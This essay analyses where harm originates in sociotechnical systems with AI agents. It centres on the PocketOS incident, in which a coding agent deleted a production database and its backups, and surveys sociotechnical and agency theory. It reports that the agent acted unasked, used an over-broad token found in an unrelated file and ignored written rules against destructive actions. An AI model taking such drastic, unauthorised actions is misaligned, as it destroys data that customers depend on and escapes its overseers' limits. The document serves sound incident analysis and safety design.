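# Locating the sources of harm in sociotechnical systems that contain AI agents

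## Sociotechnical systems, harm and what is meant by a source

A sociotechnical system, such as a coal mine or a car-rental counter with its booking software, needs technology, human behaviour and social rules together to work. Researchers began to study such systems under that name around 1950, when new machinery in British mines failed to bring matching gains in output. Some of these systems now include AI agents, which are programs that work out their own steps to complete a task. When a person or firm is harmed in such a system, the model, its tools, its user and the companies behind them may all have contributed, and it can be hard to say where the harm began. An incident at a small software company in April 2026 illustrates the difficulty.

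### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live database its customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day, before the data was restored.

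The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers try out changes. It ran into a mismatch of credentials, the digital keys that let one program use another. To get past the mismatch, it deleted a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required a key, or token, for Railway's API, the interface through which programs send the company commands, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it also gave authority over everything else in the account, including storage.

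A single request deleted the volume in nine seconds. Railway's system required no confirmation and gave no warning that the volume held live data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the hosting company's side and confirms that a deletion sent through the API ran immediately and could not be undone. A customer who deleted the same volume by hand in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the decision.

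The backups were also deleted because, Crane writes, Railway kept them on the same volume as the data. Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." PocketOS restored the newest copy Crane could reach, which was three months old. Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, while drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Farrant's Euronews report, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), puts the outage at more than 30 hours and adds that Crane confirmed on the Monday that the lost data had been recovered.

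In Abdelwahab's account of the recovery, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up any, and the deletion only made the customer's own backups look unavailable on screen. This does not fit easily with Railway's own documentation, or with Crane's complaint that 30 hours after the event Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. The recovery also seems to have depended on PocketOS's agent having deleted a whole volume. In a later thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped a live database with a command inside the database asked for the same help. The reply was that the two cases were very different, because losing a whole volume is an infrastructure event, for which Railway keeps snapshots.

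Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit tokens, so every token in effect gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest scope, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. Most of the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are restricted to one workspace, project or environment, and only the option for third-party apps limits what a token may do. A token restricted to the staging environment would have prevented this deletion, but one restricted to the live environment, so that it could be used for the live web domains, would apparently still have allowed it.

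The loss had several causes. The agent took a drastic step on a guess. When Crane asked for an explanation, it replied that it had assumed the deletion would affect staging only and had not checked. A language model composes such an explanation afterwards, as new text, so it is weak evidence of what went on at the time, but Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the agent deleted the volume unasked. Crane had left a powerful token within the agent's reach. Railway had given that token power far beyond its purpose, and had let a program destroy in one step what a person could destroy only after a delay. Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but they did not stop this one. Crane also blames an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds the safety architecture for them.

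All of these answers are true, and people choose among them partly according to their own position in the event. Crane, a customer of both vendors, calls it a Cursor failure and a Railway failure and leaves the question of the model for later. Abdelwahab focuses on the agent, which bypassed protections that Railway had already built, while also announcing repairs to the API in the same statement. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, has a field for the entity presented as the main cause, which an automatic classifier filled in with "AI". That is a fair answer to the question on the form, but it leaves out the token and the backups, which anyone who wanted to prevent a repetition would need to know about.

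### The coal mines and the joint design of people and machines

People attributed such losses to a whole arrangement, rather than to its newest machine, before computers entered the workplace. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a research body in London, was studying working practices in Britain's newly nationalised coal industry. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that productivity had not kept pace with the mines' increasing machinery. Men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. Ken Bamforth, a former miner in training at the institute, returned to the South Yorkshire colliery where he had once worked and found a new seam, the Haighmoor, where groups of men ran their own work, exchanging roles and shifts with very little supervision. Absence was low, accidents were infrequent and output was high.

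The miners told the researchers that they had revived an old practice. Before mechanisation, small groups had taken responsibility for the entire cycle of getting coal. The longwall method replaced this with machines and conveyors serving one long coal face, which a large body of men worked in stages. One shift cut under the coal and blasted it loose, the next shovelled it onto a conveyor and propped the roof, and a third moved the conveyor forward for the next cut. Managers gave each man a single task and left coordination to supervisors, who, by Trist's account, became coercive. The stages still depended on one another as closely as before, but the groups that had coordinated them were gone. The sociotechnical approach descends from Trist and Bamforth's (1951) study of this method, *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*.

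A later comparison by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in *Alternative Work Organizations*, bears directly on whether the machinery was to blame. They studied two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. On the conventional face, 14 separate groups each had one main task and their own pay agreement. On the other, which the researchers call composite, the men formed one team, shared one payment equally, and rotated among tasks and shifts.

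| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Working time that did not advance the cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Shifts lost to absence, all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts lost to accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

The researchers explained in some detail how the conventional arrangement produced these results. The cutters earned their pay by the yard, so they did not mind leaving coal for the next men to dig out. The fillers, who were paid by the ton, gave little thought to how their roof supports would hamper the men who had to move the conveyor. Of the 32% of working time that did not advance the cycle, 25 percentage points went to work that one group had made for another. Nobody objected, because the men who inherited the extra work were paid for it.

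The comparison covers only two faces. The pay system also changed along with the organisation of the work, so the figures cannot separate the effect of teamwork from that of a shared wage. The conventional face had less effective haulage too, and the 67% figure does not account for that. Still, both faces had the same cutting machines, so those machines alone do not explain why men on one face lost twice as many shifts to accidents.

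Engineers had usually worked out whatever organisation the technology seemed to require, and firms then tried to make up for the bad effects on workers with better pay or friendlier management. Trist doubted that this could work, and cites the Glacier Metal Company, where progressive personnel policies did not close the split between the workforce and the lowest level of management because nobody had changed the jobs themselves. The alternative was to design the social and technical parts together and look for the best match between them. Performance and satisfaction would then depend on how well people and equipment fitted each other, and an inspector who examines the two separately can pass both and still miss a poor fit.

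The Tavistock Institute extended the approach to other industries, including Indian textiles. Self-governing groups lasted for some time in the British mines. Allsop and Wray's *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* finds that they survived new payment systems and new technology, but lost their autonomy when full automation arrived together with surveillance systems that let management see the work.

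The PocketOS case involves a similar poor fit. Railway had built its API for engineers and their scripts, and a person who writes a script to delete a volume generally knows which volume it is and why it should be deleted. Immediate deletion was a reasonable convenience for these users. On the day of the deletion, however, an agent was using the same interface. Abdelwahab admits that agents fit the assumptions behind this design less well, because an agent works from an interpretation of its task and may misunderstand what "production" means.

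### System, agent, harm, hazard, incident

Trist used the word *sociotechnical* only for organisations that depend directly on their material means for what they produce, not for those that use technology incidentally. The rental counter easily qualifies. The software holds the booking, a clerk hands over the keys, and a rule that everyone accepts entitles the person who reserved the car to drive it away. The counter stops working if any one of these is missing, as it did on that Saturday when only the booking record was missing.

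An AI agent is a designed system that acts on its surroundings and adapts what it does without step-by-step human instruction. At present this mostly means a language model with tools, such as the ability to run commands on a computer. Cursor's agent at PocketOS is an example. A script that sends Railway the same deletion request is not an agent, because a programmer fixed its steps in advance. The token is not an agent either, because it is an object that others use and it makes no choices.

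Harm, which safety engineers call a loss, is damage to the interests of a person, group or organisation. The missing reservations harmed the rental firms, which had to do emergency work by hand. The harm is distinct from the event that led to it. If PocketOS had held an hour-old copy of its data with another company, the same deletion would have caused only an afternoon of disruption. The recovery on Monday made the harm much smaller than Crane had feared, but it could not undo the disruption on Saturday.

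A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm but has not yet done so. Before 24 April, the all-powerful token in an unrelated file was a hazard, and so was the storage of backups alongside the data. A hazard can go unnoticed for a long time. Crane did not know what the token could do, and when Crane raised the alarm, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that such a thing "1000% shouldn't be possible". Customers could, however, have learned what would happen to the backups from the caveats in the documentation.

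When harm actually occurs, the event is an incident. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents and hazards, classifies the PocketOS deletion as an incident because the harm was real and not only potential. A language model wrote the entry's reasoning, but the distinction is sound. A small difference in circumstances can separate an incident from a hazard. If Railway's 48-hour delay had covered the API in April, somebody at PocketOS could have reversed the deletion before the data was lost. The agent would have behaved just as badly, but there might have been little or no harm.

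### Four questions in one word

Someone who asks for the source of a harm may want to know where it appeared, which factors produced it, where somebody could have prevented it, or who should be held accountable for it. People treat these as one question in everyday speech, but at PocketOS they have different answers.

The harm appeared at the rental firms, among clerks and drivers who may never have heard of Cursor or Railway. They could not have found the cause at the counter. Similarly, the trouble in the mines appeared as absence and injury among the men at the face, and a manager who looked only at the attendance sheet could easily have blamed the men.

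The list of factors that produced the harm is much longer. A contributing factor is any condition or event that helped bring about a harm, so the credential mismatch, the agent's guess and the habit of keeping tokens in files all count. Some of the most telling factors are relations between things. A token for changing web domains is ordinary, and so is one that can delete storage, since somebody has to be able to delete storage. The problem was the mismatch between what Crane made the token for and what it could do. A source, in the strict sense, is a factor or relation that investigators single out as the place where the harm began. Which factors count as causes is a separate question with its own literature.

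Harm can often be prevented at a different point from where it started. Railway's remedy was to delay every deletion through the API by 48 hours. That would have given PocketOS a chance to recover its data immediately, but it has no bearing on why the agent guessed. A separate copy of the database would have spared the rental firms most of their trouble, though the lack of one didn't start the incident. The agent's guess did, and PocketOS already had a safeguard against that. By Crane's account, the agent had written rules against destructive actions and broke them. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, so the real barriers have to be in the token system and the API, where an agent cannot reason its way past them. Those are sensible places for barriers even if the agent was the main thing that went wrong.

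Who should answer for the harm depends on each party's duties, which turn on what it knew, what it had promised and what it had the power to change. A firm can owe its customers an apology or a refund for a failure that began at a supplier. Crane had called in lawyers within two days of the deletion. When Tom's Hardware reported on the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Railway had already published its explanation and its repairs, but the writer had seen nothing from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident. The AI Incident Database, which names the parties to each case, lists PocketOS both among those that deployed the system and among those it harmed.

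## Agents, objects and rules

The coding agent at PocketOS, the token it found and the written rules it broke all contributed to the loss, but they are different kinds of thing. An investigator can ask what a programmer intended, but a token has no intentions, so the investigator can only ask what it allowed. It is less clear which questions make sense for a language-model agent. Philosophers, sociologists and AI researchers have proposed several ways to sort the parts of a system, and they disagree most about the newest part, the AI agent.

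### Artefacts, people and social rules

The basic division comes from a problem in engineering. Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004), in *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*, asked whether the laws, managers and customers around a machine belong to the system or to its surroundings. They propose to include anything that the system needs in order to perform its function and that somebody could design. A tyre on an aircraft's landing gear does its work without any person or social rule playing a part in it. An aeroplane needs a pilot. Civil aviation needs pilots and also a body of legal and economic arrangements, and only here do Kroes and colleagues speak of a sociotechnical system. Its elements are technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. (In their table of possible systems, the cell for institutions without agents holds only a question mark.)

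Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, stress that an institution in this sense is a social rule, such as a law or a habit that everyone in an office observes, and not an organisation. Their example is an algorithm that a government agency uses to detect welfare fraud. The system's fairness depends partly on the algorithm, but also on whether civil servants may depart from its advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or about avoiding false accusations, and whether a citizen can appeal. Two agencies could therefore run identical software and do very different amounts of harm.

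Kroes and colleagues argue that artefacts have a dual nature. An artefact has a physical structure, which natural science can describe, and a function, which makes sense only in relation to what people do. A stick that casts a shadow becomes a clock when people use the shadow to put events in order or compare lengths of time. Measuring the stick would not reveal this function. The researchers attribute functions to artefacts, but goals only to people. In these terms, the mismatch in the PocketOS token was between structure and function. To find it, an investigator would have had to examine the token and question its maker.

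### Artificial agents and technical norms

In 2020 Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, added two elements for systems that contain AI: artificial agents and technical norms. Kudina and van de Poel explain that older sociotechnical systems also learn and adapt, but through their people. AI lets a technical part respond to its surroundings and change its own behaviour. Van de Poel calls such a part an artificial agent. Technical norms are the rules that regulate these agents, as institutions regulate people. A check that refuses any request outside a token's permissions is a simple technical norm.

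Van de Poel explains people and institutions in terms of intentions, and artificial agents and technical norms in terms of causes. A driver in the Netherlands keeps to the right because the driver knows the rule, expects others to follow it and wants to avoid a fine. The driver can also break the rule and accept the fine. A technical norm, such as a permission check, can stop a program that doesn't understand it. Artificial agents may behave as if they had intentions, but on van de Poel's view they have none, so their behavior must ultimately be explained by how the machine works.

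Van de Poel also has a moral reason for the division. He wants to take respect for human autonomy seriously, which is difficult if the vocabulary doesn't distinguish a person's autonomy from a program's. People in a system can also look at it from outside. They hold other roles, have their own values, and can decide that a rule is wrong. Designers may see this as a source of trouble, but it also lets people improvise when something happens that no designer foresaw. Somebody designed every artificial agent, so an investigator can always examine the designer's choices behind its behaviour.

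### Agency by degrees

The scheme assumes that one can tell an artificial agent from an ordinary artefact. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) identifies four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination, but does not draw a single line between agents and artefacts.

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without anyone specifying how.
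- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it for a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types queries, picks papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system takes the topic and does all this itself, and the user may no longer be able to specify which papers count as relevant.

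A thermostat acts directly on a room and behaves as if it aimed at a certain temperature, but its maker fixed the method and it does not plan. Many factory robots score similarly. Chan and colleagues call them autonomous but without agency, on the grounds that they work within a factory and affect only the intended product. That reason is weak, because a robot arm that strikes a worker has affected something else, and the accident does not make it an agent. The robots' low score for underspecification is a better reason, since engineers specified each movement in advance.

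A credential scores nothing on any of the four, but it changes the score of whatever holds it. A language model that can only write text has little direct impact, but giving it an access token and a command line greatly increases that impact. Directness is therefore a property of the model and its tools together, and an investigator who assesses the model alone will underrate directness. A coding agent that has tools and works through a broad task over many steps scores high on all four.

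Companies are harder to place because Chan and colleagues offer their characteristics only for algorithmic systems. A company pursues open-ended aims and plans years ahead, but it does nearly everything through its staff, so it is unclear what it would mean for a human to stand between the company and its effects. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use a profile of seven capacities that is not restricted to software. These include representing the surroundings, learning from outcomes and being independent of outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities, a robot vacuum cleaner has some, and an organised group can itself be an agent made up of agents.

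### A test of adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter criterion, defining agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

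The paper's worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. Cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.70, and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30. If the ice gets worse and *p* falls to 0.25, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learnt this from repeated trials will start to choose left. Right is the better choice whenever (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) is positive. The mouse counts as an agent because its rule for choosing responds to *p* and *q*, which govern the outcomes of its choices.

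Kenton and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure. They separate the events of a single trial (the choice, the position, the reward) from the mechanisms that determine how each event depends on the others. They then change one mechanism at a time and see which others change in response. Under the paper's assumptions, a mechanism that responds belongs to a decision. To find the decision's goal, they cut variables off from their later effects. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, its choice would stop depending on the state of the ice, which shows that position was only a means to the cheese.

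A thermostat fails the test because it would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about such a heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that in reinforcement learning, which trains software by reward, the training process is an agent but the finished policy, which no longer changes, generally is not. A factory robot with fixed movements also fails the test.

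A language-model agent does not fit neatly into either group. Its parameters usually stay fixed while it works, as a finished policy's do. But it also reads about its situation while it works, and if it reads in the documentation that a command also wipes the backups, it may choose another command without retraining. It can therefore pass the test, but only for changes that it finds out about. Companies are similarly limited, since they adapt only to what their decision-makers learn. Railway, for example, added its delay to API deletions after learning what an agent could do through the API.

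| | Chan and colleagues' characteristics | Kenton and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Direct and goal-directed; fixed method, no planning | Fails alone, passes with its designers |
| Factory robot with fixed movements | Direct; method laid down in advance | Fails alone, passes with its designers |
| Credential | None, though it adds to the directness of its holder | Fails alone |
| Language-model agent with tools | High on all four | Can pass for changes it learns about |
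| Company | Open-ended aims and long plans; directness hard to apply | Passes for changes its decision-makers learn about |

Ryan Carey raised a weakness of the test in a comment on the forum post by zac_kenton (2022), *Discovering Agents*. The test works only after someone has sorted the variables into events and mechanisms, and a physical system does not come with its variables already sorted. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the paper's authors replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The reply is consistent, but it comes close to treating whatever shaped a useful thing as an agent. This is less of a drawback for someone tracing a harm than for a philosopher, because when an object fails the test on its own, the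 test points to whoever made it.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the answer also depends on the variables one starts with. In one common training arrangement, an "actor" component chooses actions using a "critic" component's predictions of the reward. A detailed model of this arrangement contains two agents and a coarser model contains one, and both are accurate. A third model, which does not treat the actor as an agent, leads to the false conclusion that the system is not trying to influence its surroundings. The procedure also goes wrong when a person and a robot share a goal, because it assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error to correct in later work.

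### People and things acting together

Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, might have been less troubled by that merger. He held that people and things act jointly, and that one should not decide in advance which part of an action belongs to which. A favourite example is the speed bump. According to a FutureLearn course page, it changes the driver's goal from protecting pedestrians to protecting the car's suspension. The engineers wanted drivers to slow down, and the concrete bump now does the work of a traffic sign or a police officer, slowing even drivers who have no concern for pedestrians.

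Latour makes the same argument about the American gun debate, in which one slogan blames guns for killing people and the other blames people. *A Feel for Things* summarizes his view as being that neither does the killing alone, and that the agency emerges when the two come together. Holding a gun changes both the person and the gun. The same description fits the agent and the token at PocketOS, since neither could have deleted the volume alone.

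This way of thinking is good at finding combinations that inspecting each part separately tends to miss, but it is much less useful for sorting them. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, summarize Latour's position as the view that an actor is whatever makes a difference. By that standard, the token, the file that held it and the documentation that nobody read closely enough are all actors.

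A more serious criticism is that Latour erases differences that matter for responsibility. Timaite and Castelle cite the sociologist Monica Casper, who argued in 1994 that crediting nonhumans with agency can deflect attention from the accountability and power of humans. Latour (2002) reports that colleagues similarly accused him of confusing the moral reason that people must have among themselves with the material relations of technical objects. An engineer, unlike a speed bump, can be asked to justify the bump, and can apologise and move it.

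Latour replies that we cannot so easily assign reason and ends to people, and force and means to objects. An earlier discussion of seat belts illustrates this with two cases. In one, a sensor stops the car from moving while the driver is unbelted. In the other, the driver buckles up purely out of habit. Latour asks whether the morality lies in the currents between switch and sensor or in those running down the driver's spine, and points out that a policeman watching would see the same obedience to the law in both cases.

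The policeman would treat the two drivers alike, but an investigator has reason to ask why each one wears a seat belt. If the sensor breaks, the first driver may travel unbelted, while the second will probably buckle up even in a car that has no sensor. The source of the obedience matters because the two arrangements produce the same conduct but fail under different conditions. The charge that Latour relieves people of responsibility is less convincing. Latour's way of describing a speed bump requires mentioning the engineers and what they wanted. A description that covers people and objects together can add people to the list of contributors, provided that the investigator then asks which of them could have acted differently.

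### Is a system prompt an institution or a technical norm?

A language-model agent usually works under a system prompt, a text that its developer or deployer places ahead of the user's requests. The prompt may contain an instruction such as "never delete customer data without asking". Van de Poel did not anticipate in his scheme that a deployer could write such a rule in English. He held that artificial agents cannot directly perceive or follow institutions, because institutions are social constructs, so somebody must first translate them into computer code.

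There is a good case for calling the instruction an institution. Van de Poel analyses institutions with a grammar that the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published in 1995. A full rule in that grammar has five parts: whom it addresses, whether an action is permitted, required or forbidden, what the action is, the conditions under which the rule applies, and the penalty for disobeying. The instruction about customer data lacks only the penalty, so Crawford and Ostrom would class it as a norm, like the custom that neighbours greet each other. A company could print the same sentence in its staff handbook. In either place, its effect depends on how the reader interprets it, for instance whether a test copy of a database counts as customer data. The reader can also disobey it, as the agent at PocketOS did.

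The opposing argument is that a system prompt is a technical norm because of how it works. Van de Poel calls norms technical when they operate through physical causes, and accepts that their meaning is often not technical. A system prompt enters a computation as input and changes the probabilities of the output. On van de Poel's view, the model lacks what sustains an institution, since it has no expectations about how others will behave and no standing among them to lose. A model that disobeys its prompt could still be under a technical norm, because van de Poel allows for technical norms that an agent weighs against other considerations and sometimes overrides. A deployer can also apply a revised prompt to every new session at once, which is faster than any workforce changes its customs.

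Under van de Poel's definition, the second argument is correct. But the definition then puts a system prompt in the same category as a permission check, even though, as Crane concluded after the deletion, a prompt is only advice. It seems better to reserve the term "technical norm" for rules that hold however the agent interprets them, and to treat a system prompt as a written instruction to a machine. An investigator who finds "never delete" in a prompt has good evidence of what the deployer wanted, but not much evidence of how well the data was protected.

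A rule can also exist in several forms at once. A firm may tell its staff to get an engineer's approval before any deletion, put a shorter version in the agent's prompt that doesn't mention the engineer, and issue a token that permits deletion without approval. Each version may have a different author, and nobody may have compared them.

### Agency as something observers ascribe

The tests above treat agency as something to discover in a system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can measure agency without first making some choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from a common definition: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. Applying each condition requires a prior choice. An observer can draw the boundary around a person alone or include the stick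 they are holding. The source of an action depends on which causal variables the observer includes. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described perfectly well as having that goal, so somebody has to say why it is not a real goal. Whether a program that always gives the same response to the same input adapts depends on whether adapting means responding to inputs or changing how it responds.

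*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The paper instead proposes sorting systems into three ordered classes by how they process information, with agency possible only in the highest class.

The objection is fair, but it may not matter much in an investigation. Speed is also relative to a frame, and police can enforce speed limits because everyone agrees to measure speed against the road. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict and explain. Here they follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it is useful to understand certain systems as agents. An investigator should state which frame they are using, because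 "the agent" in "The agent deleted the database" could mean a language model alone or the model together with Cursor's software and the permissions it had that day.

Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and that it cannot be separated from accountability. They criticise Chan and colleagues for treating agency as a quantity, and quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that talk of having more or less agency is not useful. They also cite an experiment by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which some people who had used a chatbot described it as an agent and others did not.

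If Timaite and Castelle are right, the question is who treats a system as an agent, and on what terms, rather than whether it is one. They suggest asking users whether they would blame the system for a failure, whether they think it can truly answer for what it did, and whether it could owe anybody anything. They expect these questions to sound absurd for present systems, and conclude that there is little agency despite all the talk of agents. They would prefer society to license agency openly, within limits and with somebody accountable. California has done something like this for self-driving cars, granting permission to operate and sometimes revoking it.

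The view has a limit, since the PocketOS volume would have disappeared whatever anyone called the software. But ascription can also affect what people do before an incident. A manager who thinks of an agent as a capable colleague may give it a colleague's access, and one who thinks of it as a script may not read its output carefully. An account confined to the software's properties would leave out these contributing factors. Ascription also affects the investigation, since people who take a system for an agent tend to ask it for its reasons, as Crane did. Timaite and Castelle suspect that companies have an interest in such beliefs, because blame may then fall on the software.

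### What each classification tells an investigator to examine

Kudina and van de Poel mention the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax agency used an AI system that wrongly placed many citizens in high-risk categories. An investigator who classes such a system as an object first needs to establish its function: what its makers built it to do, what the staff used it for, and whether anyone noticed a difference. If the system is a trained model that no longer changes, applying Kenton and colleagues' test also leads the investigator back to the training, and so to whoever chose the data and the objective.

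The officials are human agents, so they can say what they knew and what they were trying to achieve, and investigators can check their accounts against documents and what colleagues say. Their conduct may in turn result from an institution's rules. The written rules may not show this, because an office may ignore them or follow an unwritten rule against departing from the system's advice. It also helps to ask what officials expected to happen to them if they departed from that advice.

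When an artificial agent such as a coding assistant causes harm, an investigator should examine the wording of the task, the information the agent could see and the tools it could use. The agent's own later explanation is a poor substitute for this evidence. The investigator can also rerun the task in a safe copy of the system with one change, such as a clear warning that a deletion will affect live data. If the agent then repeatedly leaves the data alone, the missing information probably contributed to the original deletion. If it still deletes the data, better documentation is unlikely to be enough to prevent the harm.

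The investigator needs the exact system prompt that reached the model and anything in the user's request that conflicted with it. For a technical norm, the investigator should find out whether it was in force at the time and then try to bypass it. If an agent and an object together did damage that neither could have done alone, someone should find out how they came into contact.

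## Nested scales and the boundary of the system

To find out how an agent came to hold a dangerous token, an investigator has to look beyond the agent and the token. At PocketOS, a small company, this happened partly because of how the company stored its keys and partly because of how its hosting company issued them. Systems like these are nested, with a task inside a company's software, the company inside an industry, and the industry under a country's laws. The system boundary separates what an investigator examines from what they treat as given. The investigator has to decide which scales to examine and where to draw this boundary, and moving it can change the finding.

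### Nearly separate parts

Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, gave an early account of why nesting makes a complicated system easier to understand. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) observed that complex systems often consist of subsystems with their own subsystems, down to whatever level a researcher treats as elementary. The choice of that level is somewhat arbitrary. For example, an astronomer may treat a whole star as one unit, while a nuclear physicist studies the parts of an atom. Simon called this arrangement a hierarchy, but it doesn't require any part to have authority over the others. He proposed to find the groups in a society by charting who interacts with whom, and remarked that an organisation's formal chain of command exists only on paper.

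Many such systems are nearly decomposable, which means that the links within each subsystem are much stronger than the links between subsystems. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but only thin partitions separate the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room will reach nearly the same temperature in a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at almost one temperature. Each subsystem therefore behaves almost independently over a short period and depends on the others only in aggregate over a long one, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the slower changes.

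If one room were hot after a few hours, someone could reasonably look for a heater there. After a week, every room would be warm, and the thermometers would no longer show where the heat came in.

Invented figures for an imaginary firm can illustrate the same reasoning. The firm's support desk has a chat agent and a case file, and its billing department has a billing agent and a ledger. Each entry below shows how much error one unit of error in the column's part produces in the row's part one step later.

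| Error reaching | from chat agent | from case file | from billing agent | from ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat agent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Case file | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Billing agent | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ledger | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 |

The zeros mean that each error spreads for one step before staff correct it. If *W* is this matrix and *x* lists the starting errors, the total error over all steps is *x* + *Wx* + *W*²*x* + …, which equals (*I* − *W*)⁻¹*x*, where *I* is the identity matrix. One unit of error that starts in the chat agent leads to about 2 units at the support desk and 0.08 in billing, so 96% of the error stays in the department where it began. More generally, if every link between the departments has strength *ε*, the share that stays is 1/(1 + 4*ε*).

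With links this weak, an auditor who finds the errors concentrated at the support desk can fairly attribute them to that desk. If *ε* rises to 0.2, only 56% of the errors stay where they began. The errors then spread almost evenly, so their location is poor evidence of their origin.

A single strong link can have a similar effect. Suppose the departments are nearly separate again, except that somebody has given the chat agent a credential for issuing refunds, which raises its effect on the ledger from 0.01 to 0.8. Then 52% of the trouble from an error in the chat agent ends up in billing. Errors that start in billing still stay there, because the credential works in only one direction. The auditor can therefore trust that trouble found at the support desk started there, but trouble found in billing may have come in through the credential. The PocketOS token was a link of this kind. Simon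 noted that nerves and telephone wires allow strong interactions over great distances, and credentials do the same.

Whether a system counts as nearly decomposable depends on how strong a link one is willing to ignore. In Simon's example of chemical bonds, a threshold just below the strength of the bonds within a molecule divides matter into molecules, and a different threshold would give different parts. The method also assumes that effects stay in proportion to causes. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that the 1962 paper does not address causal non-linearity, and that this non-linearity is a problem for near-decomposability. If the ledger locked every customer's account once its errors passed a certain limit, a link of 0.01 could be enough to trigger the lock.

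### Three ways to divide the scales

Investigators rarely have measurements of how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, so most begin with a ready-made list of scales. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen set out an influential list for industrial accidents in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He placed the dangerous work at the bottom, and above it the staff, their management, the company, the regulators and industry associations, and the government. Laws, policies and plans pass down through these levels, and people at each level add the local detail needed to apply them. Reports of what happened pass up. Rasmussen complained that each level had its own academic discipline, from engineering at the bottom to law and political science at the top, so too few people studied how the levels affect one another.

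Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, the people responsible for its design, cargo, passengers, timetable and operation had each tried to save money in their own part of the business. None of them could see how far the others had reduced the margin of safety. When a system has several defences, weakening one has no visible effect as long as the rest hold, so under constant pressure to cut costs the defences tend to decay together. Rasmussen concluded that if somebody had prevented the act that set off such an accident, something else would very likely have set it off later.

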